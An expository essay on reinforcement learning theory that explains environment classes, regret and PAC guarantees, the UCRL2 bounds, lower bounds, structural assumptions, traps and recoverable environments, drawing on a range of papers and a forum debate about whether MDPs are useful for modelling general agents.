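# What reinforcement learning assumes about its environment, and what happens when the assumption fails

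## What is an environment class, and what does a guarantee over one promise?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent can learn to act by trial and error. The agent might be a program that plays a video game or assigns drivers to passengers. It repeatedly takes an action, then receives an observation and a number called the reward. It aims to collect as much reward as it can, but at the start it does not know how its surroundings will respond. Such agents have beaten champions at Go, steered balloons through the stratosphere and completed programmers' code.

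Theorists have proved that certain learning methods succeed. Each proof first specifies the set of environments it covers, called the environment class. The theorem then has the form "for every environment in this class, the method does this well". How useful the theorem is for a real problem depends on which environments are in the class and on what "this well" means.

### History, policy, environment, value, regret

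The definitions below follow Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which states the field's usual assumptions carefully because it drops most of them. At each time step t, the agent takes an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ. The history hₜ is the sequence of actions and percepts before step t, a₁e₁a₂e₂…aₜ₋₁eₜ₋₁.

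A policy π is a rule giving the probability π(aₜ | hₜ) of each action after each history. An environment μ is a rule giving the probability μ(eₜ | hₜ, aₜ) of each percept, given the history and the latest action. The product of these probabilities along a history is the probability that this policy, in this environment, produces that history. An environment can depend on anything in the past, so a lever may give a reward now because of something the agent did a million steps ago.

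Leike takes rewards to lie between 0 and 1. Over an endless future their sum can be infinite, so theorists give later rewards less weight. The usual scheme uses a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies the reward one step ahead by γ, the reward two steps ahead by γ², and so on. The value of a policy after a history is the expected weighted sum of the rewards to come, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

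V(π, μ, hₜ) = (1 − γ) · E[rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …]

The discount factor also determines how far ahead the agent looks. The next 44 steps carry 99% of the total weight when γ = 0.9, and the next 459 steps do when γ = 0.99. A policy is optimal for μ if it attains the highest possible value after every history. If there are finitely many actions and percepts, every environment has an optimal policy.

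Regret measures what the agent loses by not having known the environment from the start. It counts plain rewards, without discounting:

Regret(π, μ, m) = (expected reward over m steps under the best policy for μ) − (expected reward over m steps under π)

A machine has two levers. The left one gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and the right one with probability 0.4; otherwise the reward is 0. An agent that chooses a lever by coin toss averages 0.5 per pull, while the best policy averages 0.6, so the agent's regret after m pulls is 0.1m. When regret is proportional to m, the agent keeps losing at the same rate. When regret is sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than m, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. Leike counts a class of problems as learnable if some algorithm is guaranteed to have sublinear regret on it.

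### A ladder of classes

Four environment classes recur in the theory, each broader than the last. Small changes to the lever machine are enough to move it from one class to the next.

The machine as it stands is a *multi-armed bandit*, named after the one-armed bandits in casinos. In a bandit, the next reward depends only on the latest action. The agent only has to learn how much reward each lever tends to give, and the best policy always pulls the same lever.

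If we add a light that shows the last lever pulled, and the machine gives a reward of 1 for switching levers and 0 for repeating, the reward depends only on the light and the latest action. This machine is a *Markov decision process* (MDP), an environment where the latest observation and the action determine the probabilities of what comes next, so that μ(eₜ | hₜ, aₜ) = μ(eₜ | oₜ₋₁, aₜ). In an MDP the observation is called the *state*, and a bandit is an MDP with a single state. Other MDPs are enormous. Most games for the Atari 2600 console, a standard test bed, are MDPs if the last four frames are treated as a single observation, and since the console has 128 bytes of memory, the number of states could be as high as 256¹²⁸.

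Without the light, the machine becomes a *partially observable MDP*, or POMDP. It still has an underlying state, but the agent receives only percepts whose probabilities depend on that state. To do well, the agent must now remember its last pull. Leike gives the example of a shopper in a supermarket who cannot see what is missing at home.

The top rung is the class of *all computable environments*, which holds every environment whose probabilities a program can calculate. Suppose the left lever gives a reward on every pull whose number is prime, and the right lever on all the others. A short program can compute this pattern, but no finite set of hidden states can produce it. If the same lever is pulled every time, a finite machine with a fixed reward sequence must eventually repeat in a cycle, and the primes never do. The class includes the finite POMDPs (strictly, those whose probabilities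 are computable numbers) and, in Leike's judgement, most if not all problems in artificial intelligence. Leike also argues from physics that the class is broad, because current quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable theories, and a physical system of finite volume and energy can hold only a finite amount of information.

### How wide is "all MDPs"?

Most of the literature uses the second rung, the MDP. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) describes the MDP as the field's obvious canonical model of an environment. It notes that every MDP has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state, and that dynamic programming can find such a policy by working backwards from later rewards to earlier choices.

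A theorem about every finite MDP is sweeping in one respect. With ten states and four actions, there are 40 state-action pairs. Each pair has nine free numbers for the next-state probabilities (the tenth follows because they must sum to one) and one for the average reward, which makes 400 free numbers in total. The class contains every possible setting of them, so similar-looking states need not behave alike, and an action that is good in one state need not be good in a neighboring one.

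In other respects the class is narrow. There are finitely many states, and the agent sees which one it is in. The 400 numbers never change, and they depend only on the action the agent takes, not on the probability with which it chose that action. This excludes any environment that responds to a prediction of the agent's policy. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, observe that theorists typically add a condition on how the states connect. The strong form, ergodicity, requires that the agent get from any state to any other in finite expected time whatever policy it follows. The weaker form requires only that some policy get it there. Both forms exclude traps, which are situations the agent can enter but never leave. Bowling and Elelimy object to these added assumptions more than to MDPs themselves, so they do not think that moving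 to POMDPs would address their objection.

Defining the state as the entire history seems to be an easy way to avoid these problems. Every environment is then an MDP, because the state includes everything relevant from the past. Leike uses the same method to turn any environment into a POMDP with infinitely many states.

Treating the full history as the state is valid but almost useless to a learner. *Feature Markov Decision Processes* (2008) likewise describes the full history as always a sufficient summary, "but not very useful". Algorithms for MDPs typically learn by returning to the same state many times and averaging what happens next. A history grows at every step, so the agent never meets the same one twice, and each of its averages has at most one entry. Even with two levers and rewards of only 0 or 1, there are 4²⁰ possible histories of twenty steps, about a trillion. *Extreme State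 Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (Hutter, 2014) shows the same problem in the equation that defines optimal value. In a finite MDP, the equation relates the values of states to one another, and the same states appear on both sides. With histories, the right-hand side always refers to a longer history than the left, which rules out any method that estimates frequencies from repeated visits.

A learner needs a summary of its history that is small but still sufficient. Hutter gives several examples: the board position in chess against an opponent whose strategy never changes, a tally of pulls and payouts for a bandit, and the probabilities an agent assigns to the hidden states of a POMDP whose rules it already knows. Saying that the environment is an MDP therefore excludes nothing unless we also specify the states and require that they be few enough to revisit.

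### One algorithm, every environment

Suppose one lever pays with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4, but the agent does not know which is which. The class now has two members, a machine where the left lever is better and a machine where the right lever is better. Every environment has an optimal policy, so each machine has a policy with no regret, "always left" for the first and "always right" for the second. This does not help the agent, because it does not know which machine it faces, and "always left" on the second machine loses 0.2 per pull on average, forever.

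A learning guarantee reverses the order of the quantifiers, so that a single policy π must do well in every environment μ in the class. We have to choose the algorithm before we know which environment is the true one. For the two machines, one such algorithm tries both levers, favours the one with the better record, and returns to the other at longer and longer intervals. If the class contains only one environment, the two orders are equivalent and there is nothing to learn. Leike calls this problem planning, and its only difficulty is computation.

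Adding an environment to the class can therefore make a given guarantee harder to achieve but never easier, because the same algorithm must also meet the guarantee in that environment. The strength of the achievable guarantee depends on which of three things it promises.

The weakest guarantee is convergence in the limit. A policy is *asymptotically optimal* over a class if, in every environment of the class, the gap between the best attainable value and the policy's own value goes to zero over time. There is no bound on how long this takes, so the policy may do arbitrarily badly for the first billion steps. The gap is also measured from the agent's current situation, so an agent that ruined its prospects early on can still be asymptotically optimal. Leike distinguishes several versions. Under strong asymptotic optimality, the gap goes to zero with probability one. Asymptotic optimality in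 mean allows serious mistakes forever, provided their probability goes to zero, while weak asymptotic optimality allows them provided they take up a vanishing share of the time.

A second kind of guarantee limits the number of poor steps. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, state it for tasks split into episodes, where the agent restarts after a fixed number of steps H. An episode is poor if the expected reward of the policy used in it is more than ε below the best possible. An algorithm is (ε, δ)-PAC, for "probably approximately correct", if with probability at least 1 − δ the total number of poor episodes stays below a bound that is polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, H, 1/ε and log(1/δ). Some writers, including Steier (2026) in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, instead call an algorithm PAC if, after a stated number of episodes,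 it returns a policy within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. Both definitions bound the learning time, which convergence does not, but neither requires the agent to improve once it is within ε of the best. Dann and colleagues note that a PAC algorithm may fall short by ε/2 in every episode, and that many PAC algorithms stop learning once they estimate that their policy is good enough.

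Another guarantee, the regret bound, limits the total loss. In episodic MDPs the best achievable worst-case regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode goes to zero. But the same total can come from a few large losses or many small ones. Dann and colleagues give the example of drug treatment, where a method with an optimal regret bound could still give infinitely many patients the worst possible treatment, as long as those patients become rare enough. Leike gives a similar example with two levers, one that always gives reward 1 and one that always gives 0. The agent pulls the bad lever only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, so its regret after a million steps is only 20. Yet at each of those steps, however late, the gap in value is at least 1 − γ. The gap therefore doesn't converge to zero, and the policy is not asymptotically optimal in the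 strong sense.

Dann and colleagues proved that no algorithm can have both a finite PAC bound at small ε and sublinear expected regret, even over the class of two-lever bandits. The conflict arises because both guarantees must hold for every environment in the class. Suppose one machine pays with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5. A PAC bound with ε below 0.1 means that, with high probability, the agent pulls the worse lever only finitely many times and then gives it up. A second machine in the class pays with probabilities 0.6 and 0.7. With some small probability, its second lever has a run of bad luck that makes it look just like the first machine's, and the agent gives that lever up too. It then loses 0.1 per pull for ever. Even multiplied by its small probability, this loss grows in proportion to time. Sublinear expected regret therefore requires the agent to keep pulling both levers for ever,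 which a finite PAC bound rules out.

They settle for a guarantee that holds with high probability rather than in expectation. An algorithm is *Uniform-PAC* if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its bound on the number of episodes more than ε worse than optimal holds for all values of ε at once. If that bound has the usual form, the algorithm also converges to optimal policies and has regret of square-root order, both with high probability. Dann and colleagues constructed such an algorithm for finite episodic MDPs. This is about as strong as guarantees get, but it belongs to the second rung of the ladder, and guarantees are weaker for wider classes. For general environments, Leike writes that a polynomial bound on the learning time is impossible, and the thesis aims for convergence without any rate.

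### Inside the class and outside it

A problem is *realizable* if the true environment is a member of the class over which the guarantee holds, and *misspecified* if it is not. Both terms are relative to the class, so the same environment can be realizable for one learner and misspecified for another. The machine that rewards switching levers is realizable for a learner whose class is the finite MDPs, but misspecified for one whose class is the bandits. Every bandit has an optimal policy that settles on one lever. On this machine, such a policy earns nothing after the first pull or so, while a policy that alternates earns 1 every time. The theorem about bandits is still true, but it doesn't apply to this machine.

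In practice the mismatch is harder to spot. Steier's example concerns bounds for linear MDPs, in which rewards and transition probabilities must be linear functions of known features of the state. An engineer who takes the features from a deep neural network and quotes the bound has no reason to think that linearity holds, and gets what Steier calls "misleading confidence". As a partial check, Steier suggests fitting value functions to data gathered by a random policy and testing, on fresh data, how far the estimated values of successive states disagree with the rewards between them. Errors that grow with the length of the task are a sign that the linear class is wrong.

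Leike lists four assumptions that are common in the literature. An environment that violates one of them falls outside the class defined by that assumption, and the last column of the table gives an example for each.

| Assumption | What it requires | A case outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Full observability | The agent needs no memory to act optimally | The shopper who cannot see the kitchen shelves |
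| Finite state | The environment has finitely many states | The machine that pays on prime-numbered pulls |
| Ergodicity | The agent can recover from any mistake | A robot that can drive off a cliff |
| Computability | A program can calculate the environment's probabilities | None known in physics, on Leike's account |

Leike gives up the first three and keeps the fourth, together with the assumption that the true environment is somewhere in the class.

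Change over time has no row of its own, though critics of the MDP list it among their main objections. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, studied systems that keep learning after release. One is Cursor Tab, which suggests code, answers more than 400 million requests a day and regularly receives code unlike any in its training data. Another is the ride-hailing company Lyft's matching system, where demand changes with the season, the hour and events such as concerts. They name four sources of change: the agent's own actions, outside events, revised goals and novelty. Much of this fits under Leike's first two rows. For example, a recommender system that keeps showing one kind of content changes its users' tastes. One can describe this as a drifting environment, or as a fixed environment in which the users' tastes are a hidden state.

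The second description is tidier but brings us no closer to a guarantee. For a city's traffic or a population's tastes, nobody can write down a finite list of states that an agent could learn to navigate. Behdin and colleagues do allow for the opposite case. A program that has provably solved checkers gains nothing from further learning, because the whole game is within its capacity.

Bowling and Elelimy allow any environment, including ones where no situation ever recurs, and change the benchmark instead. They compare the agent with simple changes to its own behaviour, such as following one fixed policy throughout, rather than with the best policy for the true environment. They average this comparison over the situations that the agent actually reached, and call an agent hindsight rational if its regret by this measure goes to zero. The weaker benchmark makes such a wide class workable,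 but they acknowledge that it leaves out the situations another policy would have led to, perhaps much better ones. Two agents that end up in different situations can therefore both score well, and we can't tell from their scores which did better.

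## What does it cost to allow every MDP?

Theorists know almost exactly how much reward an algorithm must lose while learning if it has to handle every finite MDP. The upper bounds they have proved for good algorithms nearly match the lower bounds for any algorithm. The loss depends on the number of states S, the number of actions A, the number of steps T, and how hard it is to move between states.

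For the last of these, *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) introduced the *diameter* d. For each pair of states, the fastest policy for getting from the first to the second takes some average number of steps, and the diameter is the largest of these averages. In a maze where every move succeeds, it is the length of the shortest route between the two cells furthest apart. An agent that explores may enter a poor region, and getting out can take up to d steps on average. If no policy can get from some state to some other, as with a trap, the diameter is infinite and the upper bound gives no guarantee.

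### An algorithm that assumes the best

Jaksch and colleagues' algorithm, UCRL2, starts with only S and A. It counts how often each action in each state has led to each next state, averages the rewards, and puts a margin of error around every estimate. The margins define a set of MDPs still plausible given the data. UCRL2 picks the MDP in this set with the highest attainable average reward and follows a near-optimal policy for it. It keeps to that policy until its visits to some state-action pair have doubled, then recomputes everything.

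This method is called *optimism in the face of uncertainty*. If the optimistic guess is right, the agent earns close to the best possible reward. If not, the policy takes the agent to the places where the guess is wrong, and the new data shrink the margins there.

Jaksch and colleagues measure regret against T times the best long-run average reward. They proved that in every MDP with S states, A actions and diameter d, with probability at least 1 − δ,

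Regret(UCRL2, T) ≤ 34 · dS√(AT log(T/δ))

The bound grows with the square root of T, so regret is sublinear. They also proved that no algorithm can do much better on the whole class. For any algorithm, there is an MDP with S states, A actions and diameter d on which its expected regret is at least 0.015·√(dSAT), provided that S and A are at least 10, d is not too small and T is at least dSA.

### Hiding one good action

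*On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) begins with a bandit, where the lower bound is easiest to follow. Suppose that all but one of the A levers give a reward with probability 1/2, and the other does so slightly more often. After T pulls, the agent has tried a typical lever about T/A times. An estimate from n pulls is off by roughly 1/√n, so the agent cannot detect an advantage much smaller than √(A/T). If the better lever's advantage is just below that size, the agent pulls other levers most of the time and loses about √(A/T) on each of those pulls, or √(AT) in total.

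Jaksch and colleagues build their hard MDP from copies of a two-state MDP, with a poor state that gives reward 0 and a rich state that gives reward 1. In the rich state, every action returns the agent to the poor state with probability 4/d. In the poor state, actions lead to the rich state with probability 4/d. They take S/2 copies, link the poor states in a tree so that the agent can travel between them, and give one action in one copy a slightly higher chance of reaching the rich state. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and a diameter of 100, there are 500 copies with four candidate actions in each, so the agent has to find the one action among 2,000 that reaches the rich state with probability slightly above 4%.

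A larger diameter increases the loss from the search, as a rough calculation shows (constants left out). Each candidate gets about T/(SA) trials. The agent is estimating a probability of order 1/d, so the smallest advantage it can detect is about √(SA/(dT)). But it stays in each state for a time of order d, so even a small advantage in reaching the rich state raises average reward by about d times that amount. The loss per step is therefore about √(dSA/T), or √(dSAT) over T steps.

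The upper bound for UCRL2 is larger than the lower bound by a factor of √(dS). Jaksch and colleagues conjectured that the lower bound had the right exponents for S and d. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2020), in *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality*, reduced the upper bound to order √(dΓSAT), apart from logarithms, where Γ is the largest number of states that can follow any one action. In a maze where a move can end in at most four cells, this is at most twice √(dSAT), the order of the lower bound. Other theorists have since removed Γ as well, so the upper bound for the whole class now matches the lower bound up to constants and logarithms.

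### The price in steps

If average regret is about √(dSA/T), getting it below ε takes about dSA/ε² steps. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and a diameter of 100, getting average regret below 0.1 per step takes about 100 × 1,000 × 10 / 0.1² = 10⁸ steps. An agent that takes a thousand steps a second would need a little over a day.

Now suppose twenty yes-or-no features describe the state, such as whether a door is open or a battery is low. These features have 2²⁰ combinations, about a million. With the same actions and diameter, the figure rises to 10¹¹ steps, or three years, and each additional feature doubles that figure.

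These figures show how the number of steps needed scales, but they are not proven minimums, because the theorem's constant of 0.015 is too small to rule out an average loss of 0.1. For the 1,000-state case, the theorem does establish that after a million steps, every algorithm still has an expected loss of at least 0.015 per step on some MDP in the class. The upper bound for UCRL2 is far looser. With its constants included, it guarantees an average loss below 0.1 with 95% confidence only after about 10¹⁸ steps.

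All of this assumes that states recur. According to lecture slides from McGill University (2022), this assumption no longer makes sense for an agent that is small compared with its world, because the agent experiences only a tiny fraction of the possible trajectories.

The class becomes wider still if the MDP can change over time. Jaksch and colleagues allow up to ℓ − 1 abrupt changes and restart UCRL2 on a schedule that depends on ℓ, to discard old data. Regret then grows as ℓ^(1/3)·T^(2/3) instead of √T, so cutting the average regret per step to a tenth takes a thousand times as many steps, compared with a hundred times as many for a fixed MDP. Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2025), in *Decision Making in Hybrid Environments*, note that if the transition probabilities can change arbitrarily, the worst-case regret can be exponential in the length of the task. If only the rewards change, it stays polynomial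 in some cases.

### One path among a million

The next example is deterministic. An agent makes H choices in a row, left or right, and then starts again. Exactly one of the 2^H possible sequences ends with a reward of 1, and the others end with 0. Nothing along the way indicates whether the agent is on the right path.

With H = 20 there are 1,048,576 sequences, and each failure rules out only one of them. After k attempts, no algorithm can guarantee more than a k/2^H chance of having found the reward across all versions of the problem. The search takes about half a million attempts on average, and in the worst case the agent must try nearly every sequence. This is an ordinary MDP with one state for each partial sequence, about two million in all. The bounds above still apply, but they are polynomial in the number of states, and here that number grows exponentially with the number of choices.

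In *Towards a Theory of Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, their notes on a lecture by the computer scientist Sham Kakade, Chaudhry and Ren contrast this with supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples. The same labelled photographs can test every candidate classifier, so the number of examples needed to choose among N classifiers grows only with log N, which is about 14 when N is a million. In the hidden-path problem, an attempt at one path gives almost no information about the others, so choosing among a million paths takes on the order of a million attempts.

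Poor exploration can make even a small MDP slow to learn. Chaudhry and Ren describe a maze with few cells in which the agent moves at random but goes left five times as often as right. If the goal is on the right, the agent takes exponential time to reach it. An algorithm that heads for unfamiliar states avoids this, and Kearns and Singh proved in 1998 that a number of samples polynomial in S, A and H is enough. Heading for unfamiliar states cannot help in the hidden-path problem, because every untried path looks equally promising.

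### What structure buys

A small change makes the hidden path easy to find. Suppose the right choice at each step does not depend on earlier choices, and each right choice immediately earns a reward of 1/20. A single attempt then reveals the whole path, since wherever the agent got nothing, the other choice was the right one. There are still a million paths, but the agent now knows how their rewards are related.

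In bandits, linear structure has a similar effect. When an action's expected reward is a weighted sum of k known features with unknown weights, Chaudhry and Ren give a regret bound of order k√T, ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound does not depend on the number of actions, so an advertiser who describes each advertisement by ten features has the same guarantee when choosing among a million advertisements as among a hundred.

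*Entropic Regret I*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, applies the idea to environments with many states. It calls the usual practice of allowing nearly all transition rules on a fixed set of states "too coarse", because an intelligent agent should look for patterns. For deterministic MDPs, it replaces the count of states and actions with a *prediction dimension*, the length of the longest sequence of observations in which, at each step, some pair of allowed MDPs agrees on everything seen so far but disagrees about what comes next. If all deterministic MDPs are allowed, the prediction dimension can be as large as S × A.

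An environment might consist of 100 cells in a ring, each on or off. A cell's next setting depends on its current setting, those of its two neighbours and the agent's action, by an unknown rule that is the same for every cell. The reward is an average over the cells of another such local rule. There are 2¹⁰⁰ states, yet with two actions the prediction dimension is at most 2³ × (2 + 1) = 24, and adding cells does not increase it. The essay's regret bound depends on this dimension and on how uncertain the agent is at the start. The result still requires that there are no traps and that the agent sees every cell, which the essay describes as unrealistic. A later essay, *Dimensional regret without resets*, derives another bound that depends on similar dimensions, also for environments without traps.

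Some natural assumptions help very little. Suppose the agent knows k features of each state-action pair, and the optimal value (the expected total reward from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards) is exactly a weighted sum of them. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári proved in 2020 that this problem can require exponentially many samples, even though only the k weights are unknown and it looks like ordinary linear regression. Chaudhry and Ren present this result together with a 2021 follow-up by Wang, Wang and Kakade, and conclude that positive results need strong further assumptions.

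The difficulty is that regression needs samples of the quantity it fits. Every pull of a bandit provides one, but in a longer task, the reward that follows an action is a fair sample of its optimal value only if the agent acts optimally from then on, which it has not yet learned to do. The agent no longer needs exponentially many samples if the optimal value of each *state* is also a weighted sum of known features. Under this second linear assumption, Liu and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret grows only as √T.

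Many other algorithms rely on a condition called *Bellman completeness*. The learner starts with a set of candidate value functions. If we take any candidate for the values at the next step and work back to the values one step earlier, the result must also be in the set. *An Incomplete Theory for RL*, a blog post on open problems in the field, points out that adding a candidate to the set can destroy completeness, even though the set still contains the true value function if it did before. Engineers routinely use larger networks than they need, and they don't expect an algorithm to break because its network can represent one more function.

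The post discusses whether learners could do without completeness in environments that are easy to cover. *Coverability* measures this with a number C, the smallest for which some fixed distribution over states gives every state at least 1/C of the probability that any policy under consideration gives it. In the hidden-path problem, each policy reaches a different final state with certainty, so C is 2^H. In an MDP with 100 states, C is never more than 100, because the uniform distribution gives each state probability 1/100. Coverability and completeness together are enough for efficient learning. The post leaves open whether coverability is enough when the learner knows only that the true value function is in its set, and cites a conjecture that it is not. Coverability is enough in that case if the learner can also restart from any state it has already visited, as in a simulator.

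### Competing with a given set of policies

Another way to make learning easier is to weaken the goal. In *agnostic policy learning*, the learner is given a set of policies Π and must find one nearly as good as the best in Π. The learner assumes nothing about the environment's structure, and the best policy in Π may be far from optimal. When Π is small, finding such a policy is easy in any environment, because the learner can run each policy many times and compare their average returns.

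Chaudhry and Ren describe a method for large sets that Kearns, Mansour and Ng proposed in 2000. The agent repeatedly acts uniformly at random for H steps. To evaluate a policy, it uses the runs in which the random actions matched that policy's choices, weighted to correct for their rarity. It can therefore use the same data to evaluate every policy in Π. The number of samples is of order A^H·log|Π|/ε², regardless of the number of states, which may even be infinite. When H = 1, this has the same logarithmic dependence on the number of candidates as the bound for supervised learning. But with two actions and twenty steps, only about one run in a million matches any given policy throughout.

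Without further assumptions, the factor A^H is unavoidable. The hidden-path problem proves this again, with Π as the set of all fixed sequences of left and right. For twenty steps, the logarithm of the size of Π is only about 14, but the learner still has to search a million paths.

More recent results are discouraging for the agnostic setting. According to *An Incomplete Theory for RL*, the number of samples a learner needs depends on the *spanning capacity* of Π, which is its coverability in the worst possible MDP. A learner given only a set of policies generally cannot do better when the MDP it actually faces is easy to cover, even with a simulator. The post summarizes this as "policy-based methods cannot explore".

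The natural remedy is to start the learner's runs from a distribution of states that covers what the policies in Π would reach, so that it doesn't have to find those states by exploring. Two established algorithms succeed in this setting, but only if Π is closed under improvement, meaning that for any policy in Π, the rule "take the action that looks best if this policy takes over afterwards" is also in Π. The post's author, with Akshay Krishnamurthy and Ayush Sekhari, proved that no algorithm can drop this condition for arbitrary sets of policies. The post's second open problem is whether it can be dropped when Π contains an optimal policy. Agnostic learning protects the learner against false assumptions about the environment, but for rich sets of policies, learning can be as hard as searching the whole tree.

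### A measure of how hard a class is

The examples so far each needed their own argument. In 2021 Foster and colleagues introduced a general measure, the *decision-estimation coefficient* (DEC), which applies to any class of environments. In the form that Liu and colleagues use, the DEC of a class 𝓜 is

DEC_η(𝓜) = max over M̄, min over p, max over M in 𝓜, of E[V_M(π_M) − V_M(π) − (1/η)·KL(M(π), M̄(π))]

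The reference model M̄ is a mixture of environments in the class and represents what the agent currently expects. The agent chooses a distribution p and draws a policy π from it. M is the true environment, which we take to be the worst one for p. The difference V_M(π_M) − V_M(π) is the regret of using π instead of π_M, the best policy in M. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the observations under π would differ from what the agent expects, and so how much the agent would learn. The number η sets how much regret a unit of information is worth. The coefficient is small if the agent can always find a policy that either does well or is very informative.

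For a finite class that contains the true environment, Liu and colleagues' results give a regret bound of

ln|𝓜|/η + T·DEC_η(𝓜)

The two machines from the previous section have levers that pay with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, in one order or the other. Pulling either lever gives the agent evidence about which machine it is playing. At η = 0.2 the coefficient is already zero, so total regret is at most ln 2/0.2, or about 3.5, however long the agent plays.

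In the hidden-path problem with twenty choices, almost every attempt earns no reward and gives almost no information. The coefficient stays close to 1, its highest possible value, until η falls to roughly 10⁻⁵. By then the first term of the bound is about a million, which is what it takes to try every path.

The DEC also gives lower bounds, so a class with a large DEC is hard for every algorithm. Still, Liu and colleagues report that a significant gap remains between the lower and upper bounds for reinforcement learning. They explain that the lower bound reflects only the difficulty of exploring, while the upper bound also includes the difficulty of working out which model is true, the ln|𝓜| term.

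### Are finite MDPs a useful model of general agents?

These drawbacks are relevant to a dispute among researchers on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. *How important are MDPs for AGI (Safety)?*, a LessWrong forum post, argues that the main idea finite MDPs contribute to agent design is storing a value for each state, so that when two plans lead to the same state, the agent doesn't have to work out the rest twice. The post accepts that this is useful, but argues that a very capable agent would probably succeed mainly because it never considers most plans even once. A neural network that estimates values might be doing something clever inside, and it is unclear whether it helps to describe this as moving among states.

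The poster's alternative is to treat the whole history as the state and assume the agent has good heuristics for planning. Behdin and colleagues describe a similar formalism for systems that never stop learning, in which "state" means only the agent's compressed record of the past.

The main reply is that finite MDPs are a place to start. Regret bounds are easier to prove there, and some of the techniques carry over to MDPs with continuous states, a much wider class. Any POMDP becomes a continuous-state MDP if we treat the agent's probabilities over the hidden states as the state, though finding the best policy is then much harder computationally. An agent could also learn a mapping from histories to a manageable number of states and accept that the resulting MDP is only approximate. The respondent attributes the burden of visiting every state to algorithms that treat all transition rules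 as equally likely. An agent that expects some patterns more than others can learn much faster if its expectations are right.

Another participant had used MDPs to study why agents with different goals might seek similar means, and found that the simple setting made the central ideas easier to isolate. Using more general environments would have taken much more time for little benefit.

The poster and the respondent disagree most sharply about regret bounds. The poster considers them unrealistic for AGI, because no action in the real world can be fully undone, and an agent that chooses for itself may always be making a mistake. The respondent answers that a suitable bound needs only some actions to be approximately recoverable. The respondent also regards regret bounds as a sanity test, since an algorithm that cannot learn even where every mistake is recoverable is a poor candidate for harder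 environments. This second argument holds even if the poster is right about the real world, but it supports finite MDPs only as a test that an algorithm must pass. The poster's claim was about what makes an agent capable, and the figures for a million states support it. An agent that had to learn about each state separately would make little progress, and the respondent's own proposals are ways to avoid that.

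## Why can no agent do well in every environment?

A trap makes the diameter of an MDP infinite, so the regret bounds for finite MDPs no longer guarantee anything. If a class of environments contains traps, there may be no algorithm that achieves sublinear regret in all of them, even if the class has only two members.

### Two doors

An agent has to go through one of two doors at its first step. In environment X, the left door leads to a room where every reward is 1, and the right door to a room where every reward is 0. In environment Y, the rooms are swapped. Neither room has an exit. Leike, who credits the example to Hutter, calls the rooms heaven and hell.

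Suppose a policy takes the left door with probability p. In Y this door leads to hell, where the agent gets 1 less reward per step than the best policy, so its expected regret over T steps is pT. In X its expected regret is (1 − p)T. These add up to T, so at least one is T/2 or more. Tossing a coin keeps the larger one as small as possible, but the agent still loses, on average, half the reward it could have had.

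The two lever machines with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 also form a class of two environments. In that class, total regret can stay below 3.5 however long the agent plays, because an agent that has pulled the wrong lever can pull the other one next time. The agent at the doors learns even faster, since it knows for certain which environment it is in after one step, but it can no longer use that knowledge.

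Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, concludes that sublinear regret is impossible even for finite classes of environments without further assumptions. Kosoy observes that most known guarantees assume either that no mistake is fatal or that the agent trains in episodes that start afresh, so that it can make many fatal mistakes and keep training.

### Environments that forgive

Theorists exclude traps through several assumptions, including ergodicity and the weaker condition that the agent can get from any state to any other by following some policy. Leike calls an MDP that meets the weaker condition *weakly communicating*, though other writers use "ergodic" for this condition too. A finite MDP that meets it has a finite diameter, so UCRL2's regret bound applies.

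Both conditions require that the agent can return to particular states, which is more than learning needs. Ryabko and Hutter pointed out in *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence* (2006) that it is enough if the agent can get back to high rewards, whatever state it finds them in. They developed the idea further in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008), where they judge a policy by its long-run average reward and call an environment *recoverable* if, after any finite history, some policy can still reach the best long-run average.

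If a class of recoverable environments is countable, meaning that we can list its members one after another, we can construct a single policy whose average reward in each of them repeatedly comes as close as we like to the best possible. The average may fall between these times. To keep it high, the agent must also be able to recover quickly.

Their condition for quick recovery is *value-stability*. Suppose that A has taken k actions, possibly all bad, and then learns what the true environment is. B has acted optimally from the start. We compare their rewards over the n steps that follow. The environment is value-stable if, for every history of A's and every ε > 0,

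P(B's reward − A's reward > d(k, ε) + nε) ≤ φ(n, ε)

where d(k, ε) grows more slowly than k, and the sum of φ(n, ε) over all n is finite. In other words, A can catch up with B except for a loss that becomes negligible compared with the time A has wasted. Ryabko and Hutter proved that for any countable class of value-stable environments, one policy attains the best long-run average in all of them.

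When the environments are deterministic, the agent adopts the first environment on its list that fits the evidence as its working hypothesis. It acts optimally for that environment until its average reward is close to what the hypothesis predicts. Then it tries out another environment on the list whose best possible average reward is higher, to see whether it can earn that much. If it can't, it crosses that environment off. If the working hypothesis fails, the agent moves on to the next one that still fits. The true environment always fits, so the agent eventually settles on it. Later experiments do no lasting harm, because the agent makes up for each one quickly.

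An environment can be value-stable without being a finite POMDP. In one example, an agent faces an infinite row of levers, each with its own probability of giving a reward. It can pull the lever in front of it, move up one lever, or jump back to the first. An optimal policy needs to move up only about √k levers in its first k steps, so an agent that has wasted k steps can catch up in about √k moves. A version in which the agent can move back only one lever at a time, and only the first lever gives a reward, is recoverable but not value-stable. After moving up for a million steps, the agent can still return to the first lever, but it needs another million steps to get there.

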